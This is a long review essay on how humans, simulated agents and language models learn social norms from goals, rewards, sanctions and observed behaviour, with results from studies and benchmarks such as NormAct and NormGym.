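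People also lose complicated norms, but they can preserve them by talking. Yu and Thompson (2026), in *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, taught 1,348 people procedures for sharing a virtual car park and put them in pairs. Partners paid less if they chose different spaces of the same colour, and a lot more if they both chose the same space. When partners had learned different procedures and couldn't discuss them, they often simplified or lost the procedures. The simplified versions let one person have the better space every time, so turn-taking and other sources of fairness disappeared. A chance to chat halfway through was enough to preserve the complex procedures, but Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents had no way to talk.

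### Norms from nowhere

In the last experiment, three learners started without any norms. They tried norms at random, watched each other, and converged on a shared set within 300 steps. Many of these norms had no function. In apparently 8 of the 13 runs, the agents agreed not to move when the river was more than 60% dirty, and in 6 they agreed not to move while facing east. A useful norm, that egalitarians should clean the river when it was more than 30% dirty, also emerged in 8 runs.

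The agents' assumption that everyone else knows the norms seems partly responsible. When one agent tries out a rule against moving while facing east, the others assume it knows the rule and become more likely to follow it. The first agent then treats each copy of its behaviour as independent evidence for the rule.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan add that the agents had an intrinsic aversion to breaking norms, which helps pointless norms persist. However, no agent in this community demanded anything of another, so by Malle and colleagues' definition the agents had invented shared habits rather than norms.

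### When the observer doesn't know what people want

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tackles the problem that the apple simulation avoided. It considers constraints that limit an average or a total, such as how often a driver may come close to another car. If two drivers both stay within such a limit, someone who splits their time between the two ways of driving also stays within it. The paper's program therefore treats every mixture of the behaviours it has seen as safe and everything else as forbidden, without needing to know where anyone was going.

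In a simulated driving task, the program learned from cars that turned left or right at a junction, and then it had to drive straight through. It stayed within the real limits whenever it found a way through, but it needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. With fewer, it sometimes stopped before the junction. The method is cautious because it ignores the benefits people gave up, so it forbids a route that nobody wanted as strictly as one that everybody wanted but avoided.

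Lindner and colleagues also prove that a single penalty can't always represent a limit shared by people who want different things. Suppose a library lets everyone use a computer for two hours a day. An hour is worth 10 to one visitor and 3 to another, and both leave after two hours. No fixed penalty per hour would produce this behavior. At a penalty of 5, the first visitor would stay all day and the second wouldn't use the computer at all. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's way of writing norms avoids this problem because a rule can refer to what the person has already done, so the penalty can apply only from the third hour.

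Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to learn people's wants and their shared constraints together. Their program assumes that there are a few types of people, each with its own preferences, and that certain places are off limits to all of them. The probability of a path r that enters no forbidden place is:

P(r) = [sum over types k of share(k) × exp(R(r, k)) / Z(k)]

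Here, share(k) is the proportion of people who belong to type k, R(r, k) is how much that type likes the path, and Z(k) is the sum of exp(R) over all the paths that avoid the forbidden places. The program starts with a random guess about each type's preferences and repeats three steps:

1. It estimates which type of person took each path. If a path has a probability of 0.30 for someone who loves grass and 0.02 for someone who loves rocks, and the types are equally common, there is a 94% chance that a grass lover took it.
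2. It adjusts the size of each type and its preferences to fit the paths that probably belong to it.
3. It chooses which of the unvisited places to forbid, using Scobee and Sastry's greedy search on all the types at once.

In the third step, the evidence that a square is banned comes mostly from people who had a reason to cross it. If 60% of grass lovers but only 5% of rock lovers would normally cross a certain square, each grass lover who avoids it multiplies the odds of a ban by 2.5, and each rock lover who avoids it multiplies them by only 1.05.

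Shah and colleagues tested the program on small grids of grass, rocks, water and plain ground. Ten simulated grass lovers and ten rock lovers crossed from one corner to the other, and the program received the 20 paths in random order without labels. It inferred that one type liked grass and the other liked rocks. It marked the water as forbidden, along with some ordinary squares where nobody had happened to go.

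On a grid of 25 squares, its mean squared error in mapping the forbidden squares was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a version of Scobee and Sastry's method and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' neural-network method. If every square is marked as forbidden or allowed, this is less than one wrong square on average, compared with about six and nine for the other two.

But allowing for different types of people explains little of the large improvement over the older methods. Shah and colleagues also ran their program on 50 sets of simulated paths with only one type allowed, so that it had to treat grass lovers and rock lovers as the same kind of person. Its error was 0.027, compared with 0.023 with two types, and the results varied far more than that from one set of paths to another. Allowing two types made each path only about 3% more probable. Most of the improvement may come from learning preferences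 instead of taking them as given. Allowing two types might have helped more in a test where the two types wanted to visit opposite corners.

Also, the water was a physical barrier to the simulated walkers, not a norm, and they disliked it anyway. Like Scobee and Sastry's method, the program can represent only absolute bans. Its user must also specify how many types of people there are.

Shah and colleagues' program can learn what people want, but it can't account for people breaking norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner can handle norms that people sometimes break, though it needs information about what its neighbours want.

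### Evidence that both approaches ignore

Neither method considers whether an action helps or harms anyone else. The real norms made a large difference in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's village, where the community collected more apples and few orchards dried up when the norms were in place. Cleaning the river seemed to matter most. Yet the learner initially gave a duty to clean the river the same probability as a ban on moving while facing east.

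Suppose the learner had used what it knew about the river to give the duty to clean a prior probability of 0.20 and the ban on moving while facing east 0.005. It would then need evidence that multiplied the odds by 76 instead of 361 to accept the duty, and by about 3,800 to accept the ban. This would probably have removed some of the false norms, but it would also make the learner slower to notice a real taboo that helps nobody.

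The learner also never saw anybody object to a broken norm. The 68 candidates included a rule that agents should punish anyone who breaks a norm, but it wasn't among the five in force. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that their framework could include punishment, which would be both evidence of a norm and a reason to obey it.

Both methods also assume that everyone the agent watches belongs to the same community. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's rules can differ by role, but only because everyone can see who is a cleaner. On a beach where tourists and locals look alike but have different norms, an agent that pooled them would see so many violations that it might reject the norms of both. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a 2023 method that groups people by how they behave and then learns separate constraints for each group. But the more groups an agent allows, the fewer people it can learn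 from in each. If it lets every person have her own rules, it can no longer tell whether someone queues to follow a norm or because she likes to.

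## Can an agent learn norms without modelling goals?

A dog can learn to stay off the sofa without working out why people mind. If people or machines can learn norms in a similar way, an artificial agent may not need to infer what anyone wants.

The claim that an agent must infer goals can mean that no agent could learn norms otherwise, that agents learn norms faster or more accurately this way, or that people learn norms this way. Each of these could be true without the others. For example, inferring goals might help a machine learn faster even if children don't learn that way. People might also infer goals when learning norms, even if a machine could learn them without doing so.

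### Learning from rewards

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) argues that young children learn norms through general processes that many animals share. The most important is reinforcement learning, in which actions that bring rewards become more frequent. She rejects the view that people are born with mental machinery specialised for norms.

On this account, a toddler who gives away a toy gets a hug, and another toddler who watches learns that giving is rewarded. An action can also become rewarding in itself. Heyes suggests that Victorian children who had to stand up whenever an adult entered the room often got smiles and attention as they stood. The feeling of standing up then became pleasant, so they would do it even when they had nothing to gain.

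Enforcement may start just as simply. People and other animals tend to like what is familiar and dislike surprises. Someone who behaves unusually makes others uncomfortable, so they treat him less kindly. This punishes him for breaking a norm, even if nobody has thought about norms or meant to change his behaviour.

Heyes cites several kinds of evidence. When people rate faces or music and hear that others agree with them, their brains' reward systems respond, as they do to food or money. Disagreement activates areas that process punishment. Children aged 4 to 13 who heard that a group usually listened to one kind of music disapproved of a member who listened to another, with explanations like "that's not allowed". In economic games, people who have experienced effective punishment of selfishness give more to others, but don't become more likely to punish selfish players. Heyes argues that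 if they had come to believe that giving is right, they should do both.

The brain studies are weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone who cares about fitting in will be pleased to hear that others agree with her, however she worked out what they think. The music study is more persuasive, but people don't treat everything common as right. Participants in Deutchman and colleagues' studies inferred approval less strongly from the popularity of personal preferences than from the popularity of conventions. If most people on a beach were eating ice cream, a learner that relied on familiarity alone would disapprove of those who weren't.

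Heyes thinks that from middle childhood people rely not only on rewards and familiarity but increasingly on reasoning about what is allowed. In her view, this reasoning uses an understanding of others' expectations that people learn largely through conversation. People in some cultures explain these expectations mainly by rules and situations, while people in others explain them more by what individuals think. On Nguna Island in Vanuatu, 38% of 12- to 14-year-olds fail a test of understanding false beliefs that American children typically pass at four or five. But this test doesn't measure whether someone can infer goals. The ten-month-olds who watched characters jump over barriers could infer goals, though children that young don't pass the test anywhere.

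### A norm from a single action

Three-year-olds can infer a norm from a single action. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments with 48 children each. An adult took an object and a makeshift tool out of a bag, laughed in surprise, and used the tool to move the object in an arbitrary way. The adult demonstrated this to some children. Others saw a stranger at the next table do it, either deliberately or by accident ("Oops!"). A puppet then moved the object differently, and the researchers recorded whether the child protested. Each child had four trials.

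In the second experiment, the objects were junk from a rubbish bag, such as bark and crumpled cardboard, so nothing suggested a proper way to use them.

| How the adult acted | Average trials with a protest, first experiment | Average trials with a protest, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately, as a demonstration | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Deliberately, without addressing the child | 1.13 | 0.81 |
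| By accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

In these experiments, the puppet's method had the same or nearly the same result as the adult's, and the researchers didn't vary how much effort either took. The adult gave up nothing that a child could have noticed.

By the reasoning used for the ice-cream queue, such an action is no evidence that a norm exists. Suppose there are ten equally convenient ways to move the object, and the child thinks there is a 20% chance that a norm requires one of them. With β = 0.5 and a penalty of 8, seeing the adult use one method raises the probability that a norm requires it from 2% to 17%, but the probability that any norm exists stays at 20%. The children who protested because they inferred a norm must already have assumed that adults' deliberate actions tend to show how things are done. This assumption would help them learn real norms quickly, but here it led them to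 infer one that didn't exist.

Some of the protests may not have been about norms. The researchers also counted children as protesting if they merely told the experimenter that the puppet was doing it differently. Heyes suggests that the children found the puppet's action unpleasantly unfamiliar and had learned that words like "No!" and "Stop!" change what others do.

Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the adult made the same movement in the accidental condition, and children protested much less. They seem to have cared whether she meant to do it, which takes at least a simple judgment about her goals. Heyes can reply that children have been rewarded for copying adults who act confidently, and not for copying accidents. She proposes a test in which children are first rewarded for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If Heyes is right, they should later protest when the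 puppet copies the adult. Nobody had run this experiment when she proposed it.

Even younger infants connect conformity with approval. *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* (Köster and Hepach, 2024) found that 11-month-olds' pupil responses indicated surprise when others rejected someone who behaved like them or accepted someone who behaved differently. The infants may have understood something about norms, or they may have learned which reactions usually follow which behaviour.

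### Learning from how others behave

Adults can adapt to a group's behaviour in a way that looks like very simple learning. In *Learning how to behave*, Hertz (2021) had 276 people each play an online game with three computer-controlled players. The four players collected stars on a grid, and a player could spend a turn "zapping" another. In some games a zap removed its target for three turns, and in others it gave the target a small bonus.

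Participants zapped more when the others in their group did. After 70 turns they joined a new group with the opposite habit. They adapted in every case except when they moved from a group of harmful zappers to a peaceful one, where they kept zapping.

Hertz explained this with models that keep a running estimate of how likely a player is to zap:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (what the player did − old estimate)

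"What the player did" is 1 for a zap and 0 for holding back. With a learning rate of 0.3, five zaps would raise an estimate from 0.50 to 0.92, while holding back five times with a rate of 0.1 would lower it only from 0.50 to 0.30. Hertz found that people learned faster from zaps than from restraint, which fits with how hard it generally is to notice that someone is obeying a prohibition.

Hertz built some knowledge of goals into the models, although they appear to work without it. The models learn nothing from a player who has nobody in range, or from one who is closest to a star and moves towards it. Hertz had already worked out when a player could have zapped someone and when that player had something better to do. An agent on a real beach would have to work this out for itself. The participants also learned only what the other players did, not whether those players demanded it of anyone.

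### Learning from public punishment

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that enforce norms on each other. The agents use model-free reinforcement learning, so they learn by trial and feedback which actions bring reward, without an explicit model of the world or of other minds.

In one of two simulated games, sixteen agents eat berries that come in three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it occupies, so the group does best if everyone plants the same one. But half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. An agent's colour shows what it last planted, though the agent may turn grey when it eats. Agents can zap each other, and an agent zapped twice in quick succession loses 10 points.

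The researchers gave each agent two additions to ordinary reinforcement learning. The first is a classifier, a neural network that predicts from a scene whether an agent in it will get zapped. It learns from every zap in the group and every chance to zap that an agent passes up. The second is a built-in motive to punish as the group does. An agent receives a bonus for punishing behaviour that its classifier predicts the group will punish, and loses twice as much for punishing anything else.

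Groups with these additions were more likely than groups without them to settle on a single colour, and they earned more. They didn't zap less often in the berry game, so the improvement must have come from how they used their zaps. Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred, because the system amplified whatever the agents happened to do early on.

These agents follow a pattern of behaviour and punish those who don't, so they come closer to having norms than Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's villagers, who never demanded anything of each other. They do this without inferring what anyone wants. But the norms developed within the group, and the researchers didn't test whether a newcomer could learn the norms of an established community.

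A newcomer would also need to know which actions are punishments. The agents zap each other to compete for berries as well as to enforce norms, and the classifier counts every zap as disapproval. Vinitsky and colleagues compare zapping to honking a car horn, which can be a rebuke or a warning. They assume everyone knows which events count as sanctions. When people interpret a punishment, they consider the punisher's motives, and they learn less from a rival's punishment than from a friend's.

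### Completing the pattern

A more radical proposal does without rewards too. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) describes how people might act by completing familiar patterns, much as a language model continues a text.

For example, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. The most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she recalls that eating apples is forbidden, the most likely continuation is that she eats the banana. Once she has recalled the rule often enough, it becomes part of the network that completes the pattern, and she follows it without having to recall it.

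Leibo and colleagues argue that an agent can follow norms without sophisticated thinking about other minds, because it can represent the norm itself and check anyone's behaviour against it. They accept that imagining other people's thoughts helps in unfamiliar, complicated, high-stakes situations. They quote a story by the philosopher Peter Railton about a traveller stranded in Tokyo who doesn't know whether a phone call would please an old acquaintance or burden him. But newcomers are often in unfamiliar situations, so this exception may cover a large part of norm learning.

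They also argue that their theory can explain anything a reward-based theory can. A powerful enough network, given a text that states the aim of a game and the current position, can continue it with the player's best move. The theory also explains where tastes come from. Someone who remembers many happy hours of listening to Mongolian folk music concludes that she is the kind of person who likes it. Theories that take rewards as given need extra assumptions to explain this.

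But a network that can find the best move must somehow work out what serves the player's aim. The theory removes the utility number a modeller would otherwise write down, but it doesn't show that the network can manage without information about goals. Leibo and colleagues even let their simulated people ask themselves what options they have or how they feel about someone, which comes close to the capacities on Malle and colleagues' list. They also assume that the network has already learned a good deal of social common sense from its training text. The theory is therefore better at explaining how people use familiar norms than how they discover unfamiliar ones.

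### What reward-based learners miss

Malle and colleagues had practical objections to agents that learn norms from rewards and punishments. A nursing-home robot should not learn norms by upsetting the residents. It could practise in a simulation instead, but they suspected that building a good one might be as hard as programming the norms directly.

An agent can learn from punishment only if it commits or witnesses violations, and a well-behaved community provides few. Vinitsky and colleagues seem to have run into this problem in their second game, in which agents had to clean up pollution. When the classifier kept learning throughout, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. One possible reason is that the agents had stopped breaking the norm, so the classifier got no new examples of punishment and lost its ability to identify violations. In their main experiments, the researchers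 stopped the classifier's learning after 50 million steps. This preserved the norm, but a classifier that has stopped learning can't adapt if the community's norms change.

Malle and colleagues' most fundamental objection is that an agent that learns only which actions are rewarded learns how to behave without representing any norm. It can report that an action is best in a certain situation, but not whether the reason is a norm, a desire or a habit. It also can't notice that two norms conflict. A care robot, for example, may have to choose between respecting a resident's privacy and checking that she hasn't fallen. If it has learned only which action is rewarded, it can't explain its choice to her family.

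Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier partly addresses this complaint, because it keeps what the group punishes separate from what benefits the agent. But it produces a single probability of punishment, so it can't show that two norms conflict. People can't state all their norms either. Leibo and colleagues give the example of how close to stand to someone in conversation, which people judge easily but can't put into a precise rule.

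An agent can represent norms without learning from forgone benefits. Malle and colleagues mention algorithms, some of them by Scheutz and Daniel Kasenberg, that learn explicit norms from behaviour and try to resolve conflicts between them. They say these algorithms could not use the consequences of behaviour either. Failing to represent norms is therefore a separate problem from failing to infer goals.

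The ice-cream stand example is a better argument for inferring goals. Vinitsky and colleagues' method counts a missed chance to punish as approval. Nobody scolds people for standing in line or for eating ice cream, so the classifier would label both as approved and would not show that queueing is required. To tell the two apart before anyone pushes in, a learner needs some information about what people would rather do. It might get this from a crude cue, such as people sighing in line but not while eating. That cue would work only because it reveals what they want.

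The berry-eating agents show that inferring goals isn't necessary for learning norms in general. But it is close to necessary, by definition, for learning from forgone benefits, because an observer can't know that someone has given up a benefit without some idea of what benefits her. Malle and colleagues made this narrower claim.

### Hundreds of steps or hundreds of millions

Inferring goals may also make learning faster. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner found most of its neighbours' norms in 300 steps, while Vinitsky and colleagues trained their agents for hundreds of millions of steps.

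But these two numbers come from different tasks. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents started with untrained networks and had to learn from images how to see, move and find food. They also had no norms to copy until they had created some. The other learner started with a list of possible norms and knew how its world worked and what its neighbours wanted.

The people in Hertz's game adapted to a new group within 70 turns. The models that describe their behaviour use little more than how often others zap, so learning can be fast with very little inference about goals if the learner already knows which behaviour to watch. This suggests that much of the gap between learners that need hundreds of steps and those that need hundreds of millions comes from what the designers built in. A fair test would give two learners the same list of norms and the same knowledge of the world, and let only one of them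 reason about what its neighbours want.

Goal inference also takes a lot of computation. To reduce it, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner evaluated each norm separately, but as a result it accepted some false ones. A model-free agent does most of its computation in training and then needs little to choose an action. But if it moves to a community with different norms, it may need a lot of new experience.

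### Starting with some norms

Malle and colleagues thought the safest approach for the foreseeable future was a hybrid, in which designers build in some norms and the agent learns the rest. Even with the capacities they called for, the agent would not learn everything by observation.

For a robot in a nursing home, researchers would first find out which norms apply to an assistant there, in which situations, and how strongly people demand them. The prescriptions built into the robot would give it goals, and the prohibitions would stop it from pursuing goals in forbidden ways. Before doing something outside its duties, it could ask. It would then revise its norms by listening to instructions, watching what people do and what happens as a result, noticing approval and disapproval, and asking for advice.

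In Bayes' rule, the built-in norms are starting probabilities, and a wrong one need not do lasting harm if the robot isn't completely certain of it. Suppose designers make a robot 99% sure that people queue for ice cream, and it arrives at a beach where they don't. With the same numbers as for the original queue, its confidence falls to 3% after it sees four customers walk straight to the counter.

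This flexibility also leaves the robot open to bad teachers. Malle and colleagues mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages in 2016. They reply that children also meet bad teachers, and that we have to trust communities to correct the results. That trust seems optimistic for a machine that thousands of strangers can reach at once.

Four pranksters could make the robot stop queueing by walking straight up to the counter. If it realised that they were friends playing a joke, it could count their behaviour as at most one observation, and its confidence in the queueing norm would fall only to 93%. To realise this, it would have to consider what they were trying to do.

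## How well do current AI systems learn norms from consequences?

A robot running on a current language model would probably already know that people queue for ice cream at the beach, because its training text mentions queueing so often. According to *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), AI models predict such norms better than individual people do. But recalling norms that people have written about is a different ability from inferring an unfamiliar norm from what people do and give up. The robot could know what people have written about queues and still not realise that customers at this stand have to walk round it first.

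### Familiar norms in everyday scenes

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether models act on norms they presumably know. It reports results for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, each of which controlled a simulated character in 550 scenes. In each scene, the model got a first-person picture, a copy with the objects numbered, a list of possible actions and an ordinary task, such as collecting a toy from a pickup point. The model could complete every task either by following a norm or by breaking it, for example by joining the queue or going straight to the front.

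| What the instructions included | Followed the norm | Followed it and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| A broad reminder, such as to follow traffic rules | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| The specific rule | 63.8% | 50.6% |

Given only the task, the models completed it in 67.4% of trials, most often by breaking the norm. In the queueing scenes, they followed the norm 9% of the time without a hint, 35% after a broad reminder and 32% after an explicit instruction not to cut in line. These models have certainly learned that people object to queue-jumping, so learning a norm doesn't ensure that a model will follow it.

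NormAct tests whether a model applies norms it has already learned. A few scenes, such as the queue, show other people following the norm, but most show no behaviour the model could learn from.

### Seeing a scene and seeing what matters in it

Sophisticated scene understanding, which Malle and colleagues considered beyond artificial agents in 2019, is no longer beyond them in general. The models in NormAct could usually find their way to a goal from pictures, but they often overlooked the details that made a norm relevant.

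Without help, Gemini 3 Pro followed the norm in 21.6% of the scenes Zhao and colleagues tested. Giving it five general norms from a database of more than 150,000 raised this only to 24.5%. A short, human-written description of the relevant part of the scene raised it to 67.1%. For the queueing scenes, the description included the fact that several people were standing in an ordered line, but not that the character should join them.

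Zhao and colleagues conclude that failing to identify the relevant visual evidence is a bigger problem for models than lacking knowledge of the norms. That seems right, but whoever wrote the descriptions that replaced the visual input had already picked out the one or two facts that mattered. The description of a friend's bedroom also included an instruction to consider whether to go in. A model might detect the line of people but not treat it as important. Describing everything in the scene, relevant or not, would help separate failures to see something from failures to recognize that it matters.

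Training can fix part of the weakness. Zhao and colleagues trained a small, 2-billion-parameter model to point out the relevant evidence in the picture and suggest a norm. With its suggestions, Gemini 3 Pro followed the norm in 50.2% of scenes.

### A café with strange rules

Li and colleagues made up 50 arbitrary norms for NormGym to test whether a model can learn a norm it has never read about. The model plays a newcomer who enters a simulated public place, such as a café, with five to nine other agents. The newcomer has two goals, such as reaching the counter and then leaving. The hidden norm might be that everyone must leave by the left door, that nobody may move on two turns in a row, that the queue bends one step to the right, or that agents in orange shirts must sit in the top left.

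At each step, the newcomer gets a picture of the room and a written list of everyone's positions. When an agent breaks the norm, a red cross marks that agent for one step. The newcomer knows its own goals but has to infer the others' goals. It also writes down what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is.

After 200 steps, the newcomer's stated belief is frozen and six tests begin. Three are in the same café, with new starting positions and goals, and three are in a different place with the same norm. To pass a test, the newcomer must reach both goals without violating the norm. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so the newcomer can't pass by luck.

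| Newcomer | Success in the same café | Success in a different place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Four smaller open models | 0–3.3% | 0–4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the norm in its instructions | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did twice as well when its instructions stated the norm, so its main difficulty was learning the norm rather than obeying it. Claude Opus 5 scored 95.7% on the tasks when norm violations weren't counted. It did best on norms about where agents may go (69.4%) and how they queue (66.7%), and worst on norms about sharing seats, doors and space (30.3%).

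The comparison with people is unfair to the models because the human result counts only the best person on each norm. Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, so about four people tried each one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also released stronger models since these tests, so 55.3% may already underestimate what AI can do.

Li and colleagues also trained model-free learners from scratch, for a million steps on each norm. These succeeded in at most 12.7% of tests in the café. They completed nearly every task there without penalties for violations and collisions, but with penalties they spent more than half their steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the tests they only waited. They seem to have learned that moving was risky without learning which moves the community objected to.

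### Which evidence the models use

The stronger models' beliefs about the norm improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although the models kept breaking the norm. These models learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and almost nothing from watching others comply. Most human participants said they had relied either on watching others or on both watching others and their own mistakes.

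This result is discouraging for learning from forgone benefits, because the models neglected the evidence that people provide when they comply at a cost. The measurement exaggerates the problem somewhat. Agents comply at almost every step, so even a perfect learner would learn less from a typical compliant step than from a violation. But that can't explain the worst cases. GPT-5.6 Sol once concluded that agents must not move when they were within six squares of someone from another group. It then saw other agents make 173 such moves without a red cross, and dropped the idea only after its own move received a red cross.

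The models also inferred norms that didn't exist. In Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% of the rules were invented and another 29% only repeated its instructions. In one case it described the bend in the queue correctly but added a compulsory exit route and several areas to keep out of. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner, which used explicit probabilities, also accepted many false norms, so this weakness isn't limited to language models.

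Li and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.6 Sol was just copying what it saw. They took eight norms that it had mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as always using the same exit. The model still scored perfectly on six of the eight.

The language models in *Reading the Room* did much worse at telling norms from habits. In that study, a newcomer discusses exam questions with two other agents, which reply "No response" unless the newcomer follows a hidden norm, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble". In one case the norm required a single symbol, but the newcomer concluded that it also required another symbol and two odd words, which were only habits. The silence didn't show what the newcomer had done wrong, whereas in NormGym a red cross appears right after the offending move. Li and colleagues' check was also easier because it used only norms that GPT-5.6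 Sol had already learned.

More training has helped only a little so far. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Training it to judge other agents' moves raised its accuracy at judging them from 53.4% to 79.9%, but it still never succeeded in the café. Training it to choose its own moves as well raised its success rate from zero to 13.7%, though it still hardly revised its beliefs after watching others.

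### Inferring goals

To notice when people take a detour, a learner must be able to tell where they are heading. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, May 2026) tested how well language models infer a goal from actions. The team includes both inventors of the norm-learning algorithm that compares travellers' plans. Each model saw some of the actions in a plan, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages by truck, and chose from a list of about 14 possible goals. The researchers compared the models with an algorithm that works out which steps each goal requires and counts how many have already happened.

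| Method | Accuracy with 10% of the actions | Accuracy with all the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Step-counting algorithm | 44.8% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 24.5% |

A method could name several goals as equally likely, and its answer counted as correct if the real goal was among them. With little evidence, GPT-OSS-20B named 4.9 goals on average and the algorithm named 1.3, so the model's early lead came partly from naming more goals.

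GPT-4o barely improved when it was shown ten times as many actions. It seems to have based its answers on what is usual and not revised them in light of the extra evidence. This would be a serious fault in a norm learner, which has to combine weak evidence from many people.

Surprisingly, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, beat GPT-5.4. The smaller model wrote roughly six to nine times as much text per problem, so GPT-5.4 might have done better if it had reasoned for longer. Length alone isn't enough, though, since Qwen 3.5-9B wrote even more and often gave no usable answer.

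Models are also worse at inferring people's goals than their beliefs, at least in MMToM-QA, a test based on video and text. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) reported that GPT-5.4 correctly answered 98% of the test's questions about beliefs and 50% of those about goals. People scored 88.5% on the goal questions. GPT-5.4 is older than the GPT-5.6 Sol in NormGym, and newer models may have closed some of this gap.

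### Considering what people could have done

Once an observer has an idea of someone's goal, it also needs to consider what options that person had. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) gives an example in which Alice chooses four meals. Three of them aren't among her favourite foods, because she is ill or her favourites aren't available. A language model that judged her tastes directly gave a probability of 62% to explanations in which she likes plain or comfort food, and only 5% to the two explanations that matched her real liking for Thai and Indian food. A system that combined a language model with inverse planning gave those two explanations 37%.

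This is only one example, but the first model made the same kind of mistake as the robot that inferred from a shopper's choice of peanuts that she liked high prices.

Sometimes an observer doesn't know what options an agent has. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied two simulated robots that carry a beam together. One has a hidden limitation, such as a joint that can't turn beyond a certain angle. Its own movements may not reveal this, because it might not have needed to turn the joint further. But its partner has to compensate, so a program that tries to infer the limitation can use the partner's movements as evidence too. The program calculates how well each limitation on a list, as many as 2,665 in one setting, explains what both robots did. The robots then worked together nearly as well as when the program knew the true limitation.

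If a man's daughter always fetches his ice cream, an observer at the beach could similarly reason that he may be unable to cross the sand, in which case his absence from the counter is not evidence of a norm. The robots were easier to interpret than people because the program had access to their goals, and the robots chose their movements using the same model that the program used to interpret them.

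Neither study tested whether a language model would think of options that break a norm, such as pushing in.

### Judging how actions affect several people

There is much less evidence about how well models judge what several people gain or lose from an action. Neither NormAct nor NormGym requires a model to estimate this for each person. NormGym does record how the newcomer affects the other agents, and weaker models made those agents' journeys longer, but a newcomer might know that it is in the way and lack the skill to avoid delaying them.

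A test called MuMA-ToM comes closer, because it includes questions about people's intentions towards each other. In an example from Liao and colleagues, Jessica knows that a magazine is on the table but tells Kevin it's in the bedroom cabinet, where he looks for it in vain. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 84.7% of the questions about such social goals, compared with 94.4% for people. But a model could correctly answer that Jessica wasn't trying to help without being able to estimate how much Kevin minded. An observer of norms needs to estimate this, because a small harm and a large one make very different norms likely.

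Chen and colleagues accurately predicted people's judgments using a language model's scores, which is indirect evidence that language models can quantify costs. But their probabilistic model treated each pair as a single planner, so it didn't need to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

### One model or two?

A designer can let a language model make the whole inference, as in NormGym. Alternatively, the language model can supply hypotheses, options or scores to an explicit probabilistic model, which then does the arithmetic. Most of the direct comparisons favour the combination:

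| Task | Language model alone | With an explicit probabilistic model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal questions in MMToM-QA, using GPT-4o | 32% correct | 51–90% correct |
| Goal questions in MMToM-QA, using GPT-5.4 | 50% correct | 91% correct |
| Alice's tastes | 5% probability for the right explanations | 37% probability for the right explanations |

The best results on the goal questions come from Liao and colleagues' own system. It keeps a separate record of what each person has seen, heard and done. For each possible answer, it works out which of these records are relevant, then adjusts the probabilities and combines them using Bayes' rule. If Alice doesn't know there is soup in the fridge, the system shouldn't treat her walking past the fridge as evidence that she dislikes soup.

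Within this system, GPT-4o scored 90% and GPT-5.4 scored 91%, although GPT-5.4 had scored far higher than GPT-4o without it. Two small open models scored 78% and 81%. But three earlier systems that also combined GPT-4o with Bayesian inference scored only between 51% and 73%. Another system scored 86% with GPT-4o, mainly by keeping an explicit, checked record of the state of the world and who had witnessed what. Much of the benefit may therefore come from good records rather than from Bayes' rule.

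*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) gives another reason for caution. In its simulations, a robot had to guess a person's goal without a list of possibilities. Language models alone guessed correctly 45% to 56% of the time, and adding Bayesian reasoning raised this to 57%. A method that could also ask the person questions reached 75% to 79%, and made about a quarter to a third as many mistakes as the language models. A newcomer who may talk to people could therefore gain more from asking a well-chosen question than from better probability calculations.

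Still, explicit arithmetic would prevent some of the failures in NormGym. Even if a program assumed that the community punished only one violation in ten, each unpunished move would multiply the odds of GPT-5.6 Sol's imaginary rule by 0.9, and 173 such moves would reduce the odds by a factor of about 80 million. The program would abandon the rule long before the 173rd move.

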